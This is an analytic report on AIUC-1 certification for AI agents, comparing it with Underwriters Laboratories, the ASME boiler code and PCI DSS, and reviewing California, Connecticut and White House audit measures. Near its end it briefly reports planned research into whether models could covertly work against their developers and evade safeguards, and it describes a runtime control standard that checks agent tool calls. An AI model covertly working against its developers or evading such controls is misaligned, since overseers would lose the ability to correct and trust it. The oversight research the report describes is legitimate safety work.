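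Changes to SOC 2 also come more slowly and more openly. The AICPA's working group published proposed changes to the criteria in October 2026 and is taking public comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). But accountants still have a great deal of influence. *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025) lists among its speakers the chair and a retired chair of the AICPA's Trust Services working group, one from Eisner Advisory Group and the other from EY. People from the trade that sells SOC 2 reports have therefore led the group that works on the criteria. Competition among accounting firms limits what each can charge, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to make the reports unnecessary.

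### AIUC-1's position in late 2026

AIUC-1 had a respectable list of customers by December 2026. Besides UiPath, ElevenLabs and Fieldguide, the certified companies include Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable, according to KPMG. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting software company BlackLine joined them in November. With KPMG itself, that makes nine, and Cresta, which Sensiba audited, would be a tenth. KPMG also mentions other certified platforms without naming them, so the total is higher.

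Several of these companies advertise being first. KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms, Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". Being first is valuable because few competitors have the certificate, whereas a network effect makes the certificate more valuable as more competitors get it. These announcements are therefore weak evidence that buyers have begun to require AIUC-1. In KPMG's case, the certified agent interviews the firm's own staff to record their expertise, according to CFO Dive, so KPMG did not need a certificate to sell it.

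The supply of auditors has grown faster. Schellman was the only auditor in February, but by the summer Sensiba listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as well as Schellman and itself. BSI offers the audit of operational controls, and the assurance firm LRQA has been recruiting participants for a pilot. Each of these firms now has a reason to recommend AIUC-1 to clients, because it has staff to keep busy. But most of them also sell other audits, and in November Sensiba still described itself as one of only a few accredited firms.

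Other organisations have made the certificate easier to find and use. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies in its STAR Registry, a public list of the security controls of cloud and AI providers, could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The Alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its support is not independent. Companies can list ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the same registry, so buyers can compare the two there. Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits, and Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, has added the standard to its platform. In Katz and Shapiro's account, software makes a popular computer more useful and so more popular, and these products do the same for a certificate.

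AIUC's collaboration with the AICPA could matter more than any of this. Bramwell reported that the two organisations announced a joint assurance certification in October 2026 and described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). This connects AIUC to a report that business buyers already request. A purchasing department that would never have studied a start-up's standard may accept it as an addition to a familiar report.

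The combination could also lower the threshold for adoption. If evidence from a SOC 2 examination cut the cost of the imaginary $60,000 certificate to $40,000, a seller would need 20 accepting buyers instead of 30. How much the partnership favors AIUC depends on its terms. A competitor could eventually get the same advantage if the AICPA remains free to combine SOC 2 with other agent standards. If AIUC has exclusive rights, the competitor would have to persuade buyers to ask for a standard that isn't combined with SOC 2.

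AIUC's rivals mostly offer something slightly different. In June 2025, PwC launched an independent assurance service for AI systems, which it also described as the first of its kind (PwC, 2025). According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, EY has an in-house framework for dealing with AI at the companies it audits, and auditors can assess an AI system against ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST is also working on standards for agents. The big accounting firms have not settled on one approach, and a client that trusts PwC may not care whether its report mentions AIUC-1.

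BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* (2026) describes the Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, as a technical design for controlling agents while they run. When an agent is about to call a tool or execute code, a second program checks the action against the company's rules and allows, blocks or changes it. The standard also covers a common format for recording what agents do and an inventory of their components. Its contributors released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. Two of its coordinators work for the security company Zenity, but if Zenity steered the standard toward its own products, others could copy the text and keep developing it without Zenity.

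The Agent Control Standard does not certify anyone, so it can't replace AIUC-1 for a seller whose customer wants a certificate. A seller could use it to meet AIUC-1's requirement on tool use. But the Agent Control Standard may still weaken AIUC's hold on the market in the long run. If many agents recorded their actions in the same open format, a new certifier could read those records without asking each applicant to prepare fresh evidence, and a second certificate would cost less.

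All this makes AIUC-1 the front-runner among certificates for AI agents, but the market has probably not tipped towards a single standard. Tipping depends on buyers, whose behaviour is much harder to see than that of sellers, auditors and software companies, where most of the visible growth is. Zeltser wrote in May 2026 that the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate would be buyers asking for it, but that an early adopter could use it to frame discussions about security even without such demand. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal responsible for AI oversight, told CFO Dive that not every agent needs independent certification, even though her firm had just obtained a certificate.

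Buyers of AI are becoming more careful. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), a survey of 261 compliance professionals and clients, found that 55% of firms had tightened their checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier. But only 38% had a formal programme for testing AI outputs, and nearly a quarter were experimenting with agents. Many future buyers of agents therefore have yet to decide what evidence they will demand. That leaves room for a competing standard, but a modest early lead could still make one standard the default, as in Arthur's model.

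A firmer judgment would need numbers that AIUC and its customers have not published. The count of valid certificates would be more informative alongside the number of companies that could have applied. The prices sellers pay, and the cost of adding a rival certificate using the same evidence, would show where the thresholds are. The most useful figure would be the share of buyers who require AIUC-1 by name and would refuse a comparable certificate, because it determines whether a seller could switch if the price rose. Renewals will provide some early evidence. UiPath announced its 12-month certificate in March 2026, so by spring 2027 it and other early adopters will have had to decide whether the certificate is worth paying for again, when having been first brings little advantage.

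## How private safety standards became compulsory in practice

UiPath and the other early adopters can still let their AIUC-1 certificates lapse. The third premise is that insurers, buyers or law will eventually make certification compulsory. Other private safety standards have become compulsory in practice. Three American cases, covering electrical products, steam boilers and card payments, differ considerably in how this happened and in how much power the standard's owner gained.

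### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products, is the closest precedent for AIUC. It wrote the requirements, ran the tests and issued the certificates, and insurers supported it as it grew. Its founder, the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill Jr., had inspected installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and many of them posed serious risks of shock and fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

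The laboratory published its first list of approved electrical fittings in 1898. In 1901 it took its name from a new sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, the laboratory's charter was to test appliances and contract with manufacturers about recommending them to insurance organisations.

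In a 1912 address, the Board's president, George Babb, said that the Board had paid for UL's buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends (reprinted in Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 49*). Manufacturers paid roughly what it cost to test their products. The insurers therefore gained from fewer fires and had nothing to gain from higher test fees. AIUC is in almost the reverse position, because it earns money from certification while another company pays the claims.

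Some manufacturers still resisted. UL and the makers of rubber-covered wire argued for five years before they settled on factory inspections and labels. Most makers of fire hose were cooperating or negotiating in 1912, but the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company had sued the Board in December 1911, alleging that it was a monopoly in restraint of trade. Babb said it was the first lawsuit in the Board's long history. A judge had struck out some of the allegations, and the Board was appealing to have more removed. The lawsuit shows that manufacturers were worried about insurers' backing for a private laboratory more than a century ago, though it doesn't prove that UL had a monopoly.

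### Codes that named the laboratory

Building codes gave UL a second source of demand. Cities frequently wrote its standards into their codes, as Cheit (1990) explains in *Setting Safety Standards*, and large retailers such as J. C. Penney put private safety standards into their purchase orders. People in the trade commonly said that nobody could sell an electric appliance in the United States without a UL listing. UL's own engineers wrote its standards, and more than 500 were in force by the 1980s, while the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973.

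Federal rules then added to UL's advantage. After Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, the agency required laboratory approval for certain equipment. Some of its rules accepted any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" and gave UL and Factory Mutual, a certifier owned by insurance companies, as examples. Other rules, such as the one for fire extinguishers on vehicles carrying explosives, required approval from either UL or Factory Mutual.

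By the late 1970s, people already disagreed about whether this amounted to a monopoly. Rawie (1980) set out both sides in *Economics of the Product Certification Industry*, a report for the National Bureau of Standards. Senator James Abourezk, who chaired hearings on the subject, said governments had helped create a "quasimonopoly" by naming laboratories in codes and purchasing rules. UL replied that it led the market because it provided a good service. It also testified that 18 states had formally interpreted the phrase "approved equipment" and that 17 of them accepted other laboratories.

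UL's figures show that the law often allowed an alternative, but not that manufacturers could rely on one. Officials had few criteria for deciding which laboratories were "nationally recognized", so an inspector might accept only a familiar laboratory even where the code allowed others. Critics on the Federal Trade Commission's staff argued that weak competition could raise prices and keep products off the market, but Rawie noted that they relied on about twenty incidents, many disputed, and had no industry-wide data.

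In 1984 OSHA conceded that its rules had "effectively established" a duopoly for UL and Factory Mutual, and perhaps a monopoly where only one of them tested a type of equipment. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) quotes the admission in its history of the dispute. The article openly sides with MET, a small rival laboratory in Baltimore, but the admission is still strong evidence because it came from the agency that wrote the rules.

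### Fifteen years to admit a competitor

MET applied for OSHA's approval in May 1974. OSHA had published a procedure for approving laboratories the year before but never put it into effect. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA agreed in a settlement to remove the names of UL and Factory Mutual and to create a workable procedure. It then missed its own March 1984 deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and an irritated judge gave the agency 120 days.

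OSHA published the new rule, *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials*, in the *Federal Register* in 1988. It removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions, 13 of which had required approval from one or both of them. Any laboratory could now apply for recognition. To qualify, it had to be able to carry out the tests, inspect factories and check products in the field, be independent of the manufacturers and employers concerned, and have a fair procedure for complaints. Neither UL nor Factory Mutual objected to the change, and UL's representative had told OSHA, "We don't want to be singled out, named."

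MET won recognition in 1989, 15 years after it first applied, but UL kept some advantages. OSHA recognised UL automatically for five years from June 1988, without the limits it placed on newcomers. MET could test only to standards that OSHA had approved for it, and each addition could take months or years, while UL could use a new standard at once. Courts had held in several product liability cases that manufacturers have a duty to use the latest standards, so MET feared that its customers would go back to UL whenever a standard changed.

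This kind of delay would do more damage with AIUC-1, which changes every quarter. If a regulator allowed other certifiers to test against it but took three months to approve them for each revision, those certifiers would always be about one version behind AIUC.

The five years ended in 1993, but OSHA let UL's temporary recognition continue while it considered UL's application. MET sued for a third time. The case revealed that OSHA's lead auditor thought several UL programmes, which let manufacturers do some of the testing themselves, appeared to go beyond OSHA's interpretation of its rules. In February 1995 the court ordered OSHA to finish its review promptly. In March the agency issued a new interpretation that allowed much of what UL was doing but still barred manufacturers from certifying their own products. It recognised UL in June.

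Compliance Engineering concludes that OSHA changed its rules because it could not shut UL down. The programmes may have been sound, since nobody had shown that they endangered workers. But billions of dollars' worth of products depended on UL, and a regulator in that position will find it hard to refuse the dominant certifier anything. Competition between certifiers therefore matters to the regulator as well as to customers, because the regulator can suspend one of several laboratories without stopping trade.

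UL still dominated in 1995 despite competition, with at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment, and well over 90% for components. But manufacturers could get competing quotes, and Compliance Engineering reports that costs fell and waits became much shorter, though it gives no figures. By January 2020 OSHA recognised 19 laboratories, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) by Intertek, a competitor of UL.

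### How UL's text outlasted its hold on testing

When OSHA removed UL's name as a required laboratory, it kept the references to UL's standards. The Federal Register notice says that UL had written most of the standards used to test the equipment. These standards had also gone through the approval process of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which checks that standards are developed through fair procedures. One laboratory seeking recognition told OSHA that it planned to use only these standards because it did not write its own.

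New competitors therefore spread the use of UL's standards even as they took some of its customers. A manufacturer that found UL slow or expensive could go to another laboratory, which would test the product against the same requirements and put its own mark on it. UL lost some of its power over fees and waiting times but kept much of its influence over what counted as a safe product.

OSHA also limited that influence. A laboratory could use a standard that offered adequate safety and came from a process that considered the views of industry, users, consumers and government, among others. It could also use one with ANSI's safety designation, but OSHA kept the right to reject any standard it thought would reduce workers' safety. OSHA still controls the list. In February, its *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026) removed several standards and changed what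 some laboratories could test. The same month, its notice *UL LLC* (2026) announced that UL had applied to expand its recognition, as any other laboratory would have to.

UL has since divided its work between separate organisations. The testing business, UL Solutions, is now a listed company. In 2025 it had revenue of about $3.1 billion, some 61% of it from certification testing and follow-up checks, and an adjusted profit margin, before interest, tax and depreciation, of nearly 26% (UL Solutions, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The insurers' policy, by contrast, was to charge at cost. The standards now belong to a nonprofit affiliate, UL Standards & Engagement, which was to hold 98.4% of the votes in UL Solutions after the stock market listing, according to a UL Solutions share prospectus. The organisation that writes the standards therefore still has a financial interest in the sale of certificates.

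UL Solutions describes its industry as fragmented and intensely competitive, but it lists any requirement to accept other companies' test results or component certifications as a risk to its business. In a 1995 interpretation, OSHA allowed recognised laboratories to accept each other's data but did not require it. A manufacturer that wants the UL mark on a finished product may therefore have good reason to have UL certify the parts too. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, and it may help explain why UL's share was highest in components.

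### Boilers and state law

Steam boilers were far more dangerous than early electrical wiring. In 1880, 159 exploded in the United States, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), by the pipe contractor JF Ahern, puts the total for the decade at more than 2,000. Inspections were haphazard, and operators regularly turned up the pressure. In 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts.

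Massachusetts passed a boiler law two years later, and Ohio followed in 1911. A manufacturer selling in several states now had to expect different rules in each. That year the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee to write a common specification. ASME published the first code in 1914–15, after less successful attempts at standardisation. Volunteers wrote it, including people from companies that made or used boilers.

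States then made the code compulsory by statute. ASME says that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it. Madiha El Mehelmy Kotb, then ASME's president, recalled at the code's centenary that in 1914 there was no system for applying it uniformly, so people had to build one. Under the resulting system, ASME's committees write the code and ASME authorises manufacturers to use its stamp, but ASME does not test the boilers. Rawie noted that a qualified inspector from outside the manufacturer has to check the work at the factory.

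ASME therefore has a near-monopoly on the text in North America, though it doesn't control every inspection. States decide which sections to adopt, so they have a say that AIUC's customers lack. These arrangements did not prevent abuse, as the Hydrolevel antitrust case against ASME later showed.

The benefits appear to have been large. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards with making modern pressure vessels reliable and catastrophic failures rare. Steel, welding and inspection also improved over the century, so the code alone cannot explain the change. But inspectors had little to enforce before the code existed, and a manufacturer can now build to one set of rules for nearly the whole continent. A rival boiler code might have reduced ASME's power but made inspectors' jobs harder.

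### Card payments and private fines

The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, became compulsory within a few years. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security programmes into a single standard in December 2004, and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. The standard covers matters such as firewalls, encryption and who may see card numbers. Merchants and banks can comment on changes, but the card companies control the council.

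The card companies enforce the standard through contracts. The bank that processes a merchant's card payments has agreed to follow the card companies' rules. If the merchant does not comply, Visa can fine the bank, which recovers the money from the merchant. Visa announced that from late 2007 it would fine banks between $5,000 and $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown compliance. A merchant that refused altogether could lose the ability to take cards, and few could survive that. The largest merchants also have to pay for an annual assessment, though they can choose among many competing assessors.

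Merchants complained to Congress in 2009. The chief information officer of Michaels, a chain of craft shops, told a House subcommittee that the requirements were expensive, confusing, and subjectively interpreted and enforced. The National Retail Federation objected that retailers had to keep card numbers to settle disputed payments, and then pay to protect data they did not want. It asked the card companies to let shops keep only an authorisation code and a shortened receipt.

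Visa replied that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators reached that conclusion after each breach. Hannaford, a supermarket chain, and Heartland, a payment processor, had both passed assessments before their breaches came to light. The standard has so many detailed requirements that an investigator who knows thieves got in can probably find one the company had not met. Visa could have made a better case by comparing breach rates at merchants that had passed an assessment with those at similar merchants that had not. But the complaint about storage had some effect. In 2010 Visa told banks to accept shortened or disguised card numbers when merchants disputed a payment.

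The charges could be much larger than the monthly fines. After hackers broke into the systems of Genesco, a shoe and clothing retailer, Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13.3 million, which they passed on to the company. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the charges were unlawful and that it had not broken the rules Visa accused it of breaking. They eventually settled. A merchant with enough money could therefore challenge the card companies in court, but only after it had paid. For a small shop, a lawsuit could easily have cost more than the fine.

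State law then reinforced the contracts. Since January 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. In return, a compliant business is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. Because the law refers to the current version, the card companies' council can change what Nevada requires by publishing an update. In 2007, Minnesota had instead written one important rule into its own statute, which the council cannot change. The rule forbids merchants to keep security codes and similar data after a payment has gone through.

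### Comparing the levers

| Lever | Example | Cost of refusing | Main limit on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | UL in the early 1900s | Products that insurers may not accept | Insurers paid for the laboratory and wanted fewer fires |
| Contract | PCI DSS | Fines, or no card payments | Assessors compete, but the card companies control the text |
| Building and workplace codes | UL before and after 1988 | Equipment that inspectors reject | OSHA opened testing to rival laboratories |
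| Statute | ASME boiler code | A boiler that cannot lawfully operate | Committees write the text, and states choose what to adopt |

All four levers have made private standards compulsory in practice, so the third premise is a real possibility. But insurers and buyers were powerful in these cases because they acted together. The National Board spoke for an association of fire insurers, and the five card companies jointly adopted one standard. If a single insurer required AIUC-1, a supplier could look for another, but it would have few alternatives if most insurers required it. Nobody yet controls access to customers for AI agents the way the card companies control card payments. A large software marketplace that required the certificate from every seller would come closest.

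Contracts can make a standard compulsory quickly, but they can also change quickly. Visa altered its position on card numbers within a few years of the retailers' complaint. MET needed 15 years and two lawsuits to get recognition under OSHA's rules, even though the agency accepted early on that competition was desirable. A legislature that wants AI companies to get independent checks can avoid much of this trouble by requiring a type of evidence that any qualified certifier can provide, rather than naming a company. It can also adopt a dated version of a standard, so later changes need its approval.

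UL's history also shows that a compulsory standard need not create a lasting monopoly. After 1988, manufacturers still had to meet UL's requirements, but they no longer had to buy the test from UL. A competent laboratory could instead test to a published UL standard, and OSHA would recognise the result. Competitors could not do the same with AIUC-1 as it stands, because AIUC keeps the technical testing to itself. If insurers or a state made AIUC-1 compulsory, rival certifiers would need permission to use the text, along with either AIUC's test scenarios or a way to show that their own were as demanding.

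## Where governments now rely on private AI auditors and standards

As of December 2026, none of the main American and European measures on AI audits requires AIUC-1 or any other company's standard by name. Such a requirement from a legislature would be the surest way to make a private AI standard compulsory, much as federal workplace rules once required approval from UL or Factory Mutual. But California now gives some audits weight in court, Connecticut lets private organisations write safety criteria, and six technology companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. The third premise is therefore not yet true in law, though some of these measures could make a popular private standard harder to avoid.

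How much they could do so depends on whose standard counts, who approves the auditor and what a company gains from an audit.

| Measure | Whose standard counts | Who approves the auditor | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards that a state agency identifies or the industry widely recognises | The state agency | Evidence to use in a lawsuit |
| Connecticut's pilot | Private criteria that serve the state's goals | The state | A seal, and perhaps some help in court |
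| White House Accord | Minimum standards for internal controls, due in January 2027 | Nobody, as the companies choose | No legal benefit |
| Article 40 of the EU's AI Act | European standards that the Commission has cited | National authorities, where the Act requires an outside assessor | A presumption of compliance |

### California chooses auditors and lets them propose the tests

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Senate gave final approval to a version without the commission by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will decide which private auditors qualify as independent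 verification organisations (IVOs).

The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading audit reports, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

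Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. This flexibility is useful because assessors still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they want to know, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains. A statute that fixed one set of tests might preserve bad ones for years. But the agency will have to judge applicants partly on tests the applicants designed. If one applicant checks for unauthorised payments with 500 attacks and another with 5,000, the larger set is worse if all 5,000 are variations on one trick. The agency needs staff who can recognise such weaknesses.

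Working groups are meant to supply some of that expertise. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the Legislature. Competitors will probably object if one company tries to tailor the criteria to its own product, but they have less reason to object to criteria that make audits easy for all of them. The agency is to consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", but SB 813 does not guarantee them a place in the working groups.

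An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. For example, it could charge a flat fee of $60,000, but not $40,000 plus a $20,000 bonus for passing. An IVO could still favor a company in the hope of repeat business. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs.

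Starting no sooner than a year after its designation, each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. The IVO can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. An owner of secret test scenarios could therefore become an IVO without publishing them.

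### How popularity could acquire legal force

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It regulates anyone who performs a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California must register. A software company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate only to please its customers can still buy one from an unregistered firm, unless the audit also covers controls that state law requires.

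CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law, which requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" appropriate to the system, where such standards exist. If AIUC-1 became the best-known standard for AI agents, an auditor would therefore have a legal reason to use it, and could hesitate to use a better but little-known one. The second premise, early adoption, would then help make the third one true. But the law does not limit auditors to a single standard, and it lists ISO, NIST and the accountancy bodies as examples of organisations whose standards they might apply.

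Auditors must meet independence rules in the statute. For instance, they may not audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited system at the client within the past 12 months. A licensed accounting firm automatically satisfies these rules if it follows its professional standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. The state accountancy board then investigates any complaints against the firm.

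California therefore already relies on rules that one private association writes, at least for accountants. That association also partners with AIUC on the certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. An accounting firm selling the joint product could start selling covered audits under rules it already knows, while a small technical laboratory would have to build its compliance from scratch. But the laboratory can still register, and AB 1405 does not require accountants to use AIUC-1.

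Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline or start date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

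The order sets a December 2027 deadline for the registry, which leaves auditors 13 months to register before the ban begins. A law firm's guide on Mondaq (2026) gives that date in one passage but May 2027 in another.

### What an audit is worth in court

Neither California law requires an AI company to get an audit. SB 813 instead gives companies an incentive to get one. Under section 8898.4(b), in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

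A defendant can cite the audit as evidence of care, but the court can still find the defendant liable. Nevada's law on card payments gives businesses far more protection, because it generally frees a compliant business from damages after a breach. California's clause also refers to performing an audit, not passing one. If the audit found that an agent could make unauthorised payments and the company deployed it anyway, the injured customer's lawyer might use the report as evidence against the company.

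The clause depends on the standard and does not mention who did the audit. When the agency draws up its criteria for IVOs, it must "identify and consider" existing standards, including those from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. AIUC-1 could easily be among them. A court might decide that every standard the agency considered counts as "identified", in which case dozens could qualify. If only standards on a short official list count, their owners would have a strong reason to lobby for a place on it. Competition would suffer most if the list had only one standard for AI agents.

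Mondaq's guide calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An invented example shows how much that might matter. A seller thinks it has a 5% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost $4 million, an expected loss of $200,000. If an audit cut that by a tenth, it would be worth $20,000 in court. Suppose, as before, that a certificate costs $60,000 and each buyer who accepts it brings in $2,000. The seller now needs 20 such buyers to break even instead of 30:

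($60,000 − $20,000) / $2,000 = 20

This gives companies a real push toward certification, but one with few customers or little fear of lawsuits could still decline. It would also help any rival standard that the agency identified. SB 813 helps keep rivals affordable by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits and reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq's guide gives ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 as examples, though a company would still have to fill any gaps.

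### Could the owner of a standard become an IVO?

SB 813 has no rule against an IVO using a standard that it owns. AIUC, for example, could propose AIUC-1 as its method and its own attack scenarios as its benchmark. The agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria that would settle the details.

SB 813 defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts audits connected with state law, but another clause says an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will need to reconcile these provisions, though AIUC could avoid the problem by adding checks on California's legal requirements to its audits.

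The independence rules would be a bigger obstacle. They mainly concern the auditor's relationship with its client, so owning the standard does not disqualify AIUC. AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work covers systems, controls and assessments that the auditor designed or developed for that client, whereas AIUC wrote its standard for the whole market. If AIUC designed a spending limit for a client's agent, it could not then audit the limit. Its initial gap assessment comes closer to breaking the ban, but it seems acceptable for AIUC to point out that a spending limit is missing, as long as it does not draft one.

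Insurance is the hardest part. In the earlier example, AIUC charged $50,000 for certification and then kept $20,000 in commission on a policy that the client could buy only with a certificate. The $50,000 satisfies SB 813's payment rule if AIUC earns it whatever the result, but AIUC earns the $20,000 only if the agent passes. AIUC could argue that the commission pays for a separate service, and a lenient agency might agree. But SB 813 also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgment, which gives the agency enough discretion to refuse AIUC unless it stops insuring the agents it assesses.

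So the owner of a standard could probably become an IVO if it met certain conditions. That alone would not create a monopoly, because SB 813 does not limit the number of IVOs and the others could use different standards. AIUC might not need to apply, because an accounting firm such as Sensiba could become an IVO and audit against AIUC-1 with AIUC's permission, while AIUC collected the testing fees. The state's conflict-of-interest checks would then apply mainly to Sensiba, unless the agency also treated AIUC's tests as covered audits.

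The agency could ask each applicant who owns the standard it will use and who can withdraw permission to use it. It could also favour standards that any qualified IVO may apply. OSHA did something similar with UL's standards in 1988.

### California's plan for compulsory audits

Newsom's September order also asked for ideas about the developers of the most advanced models. One idea was to require independent verification of their safety reports under standards that an IVO had judged adequate. Under that requirement, a company that was both an IVO and the owner of a standard could have judged its own standard adequate and applied it to developers who had no right to refuse an audit. That would have come close to making the third premise true by law.

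Under the recommendations returned in November, the state would instead set baseline standards, rather than the companies, and developers would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. No private company would have the final say on what the compulsory audits required.

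IVOs would still have a lot of influence through the test procedures. If the state required developers to show that a model "resists attempts to misuse it for cyberattacks", the IVO would have to decide how skilled the attackers should be, how long they get and how many successful attacks mean the model fails. If most IVOs bought the same test from one supplier, that supplier would in effect be writing the requirement. With access to the unredacted findings, the state could at least notice this.

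The plan would also let the state revoke an IVO's licence. CalMatters reports that the experts want California to consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting developers choose them. They also propose a surcharge on audit fees to help fund CalCompute, a public computing project. A percentage surcharge would give the state a small conflict of interest, because it sets the requirements and would collect more when audits cost more. These proposals are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will soon take over from Newsom.

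### Connecticut lets IVOs write the criteria

Connecticut has gone further than California in openly giving private organisations the job of writing standards. According to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for IVO laws, the state sets safety goals, and IVOs develop the technical criteria and assess products against them. The pilot allows up to five IVOs, and AI companies can choose whether to take part. Fathom was announcing HB 5222, but it said that an earlier bill, SB 5, contained similar language. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026).

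The obvious objection is that an independent verification organization (IVO) would write the criteria, apply them and earn fees from the companies that pass. Supporters reply that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good criteria and that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation. Fathom describes IVOs as a marketplace working toward goals that the state controls, and compares them with financial auditors and product safety certifiers.

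The reply is reasonable about who has the expertise, but how well it guards against private control depends on how specific the goals are. A goal such as "agents should not make unauthorised payments" lets an IVO require almost anything, from a spending limit to a written policy, while "no unauthorised payment above $100 in an agreed set of tests" leaves it much less room. A cap of five IVOs would give companies some choice but could protect the first five from a better sixth, and SB 813 has no such cap.

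Fathom says that verified companies would get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" if someone sues them. But a lawyer writing in Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use Of AI In Employment* (2026) says that SB 5 creates a programme for third-party risk assessments without making them broadly admissible as a defence in cases about AI models. The lawyer's account is safer to rely on because Fathom was promoting the legislation. Most of the programme's commercial value may therefore come from the seal, which will matter only if customers recognise it.

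### The White House Accord and the fight over state laws

The federal government has relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies then have until 31 January 2027 to settle what the auditors will check by setting minimum standards for their internal controls.

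Auditors have complained that the Accord sets no rules for them. They are partly self-interested, since a formal qualification would keep out competitors, but the problem is real. A company that hires an accounting firm to review its approval records and one that lets researchers study an unreleased model for months could both claim to have an external auditor.

OpenAI has signed research agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitment under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's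 own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

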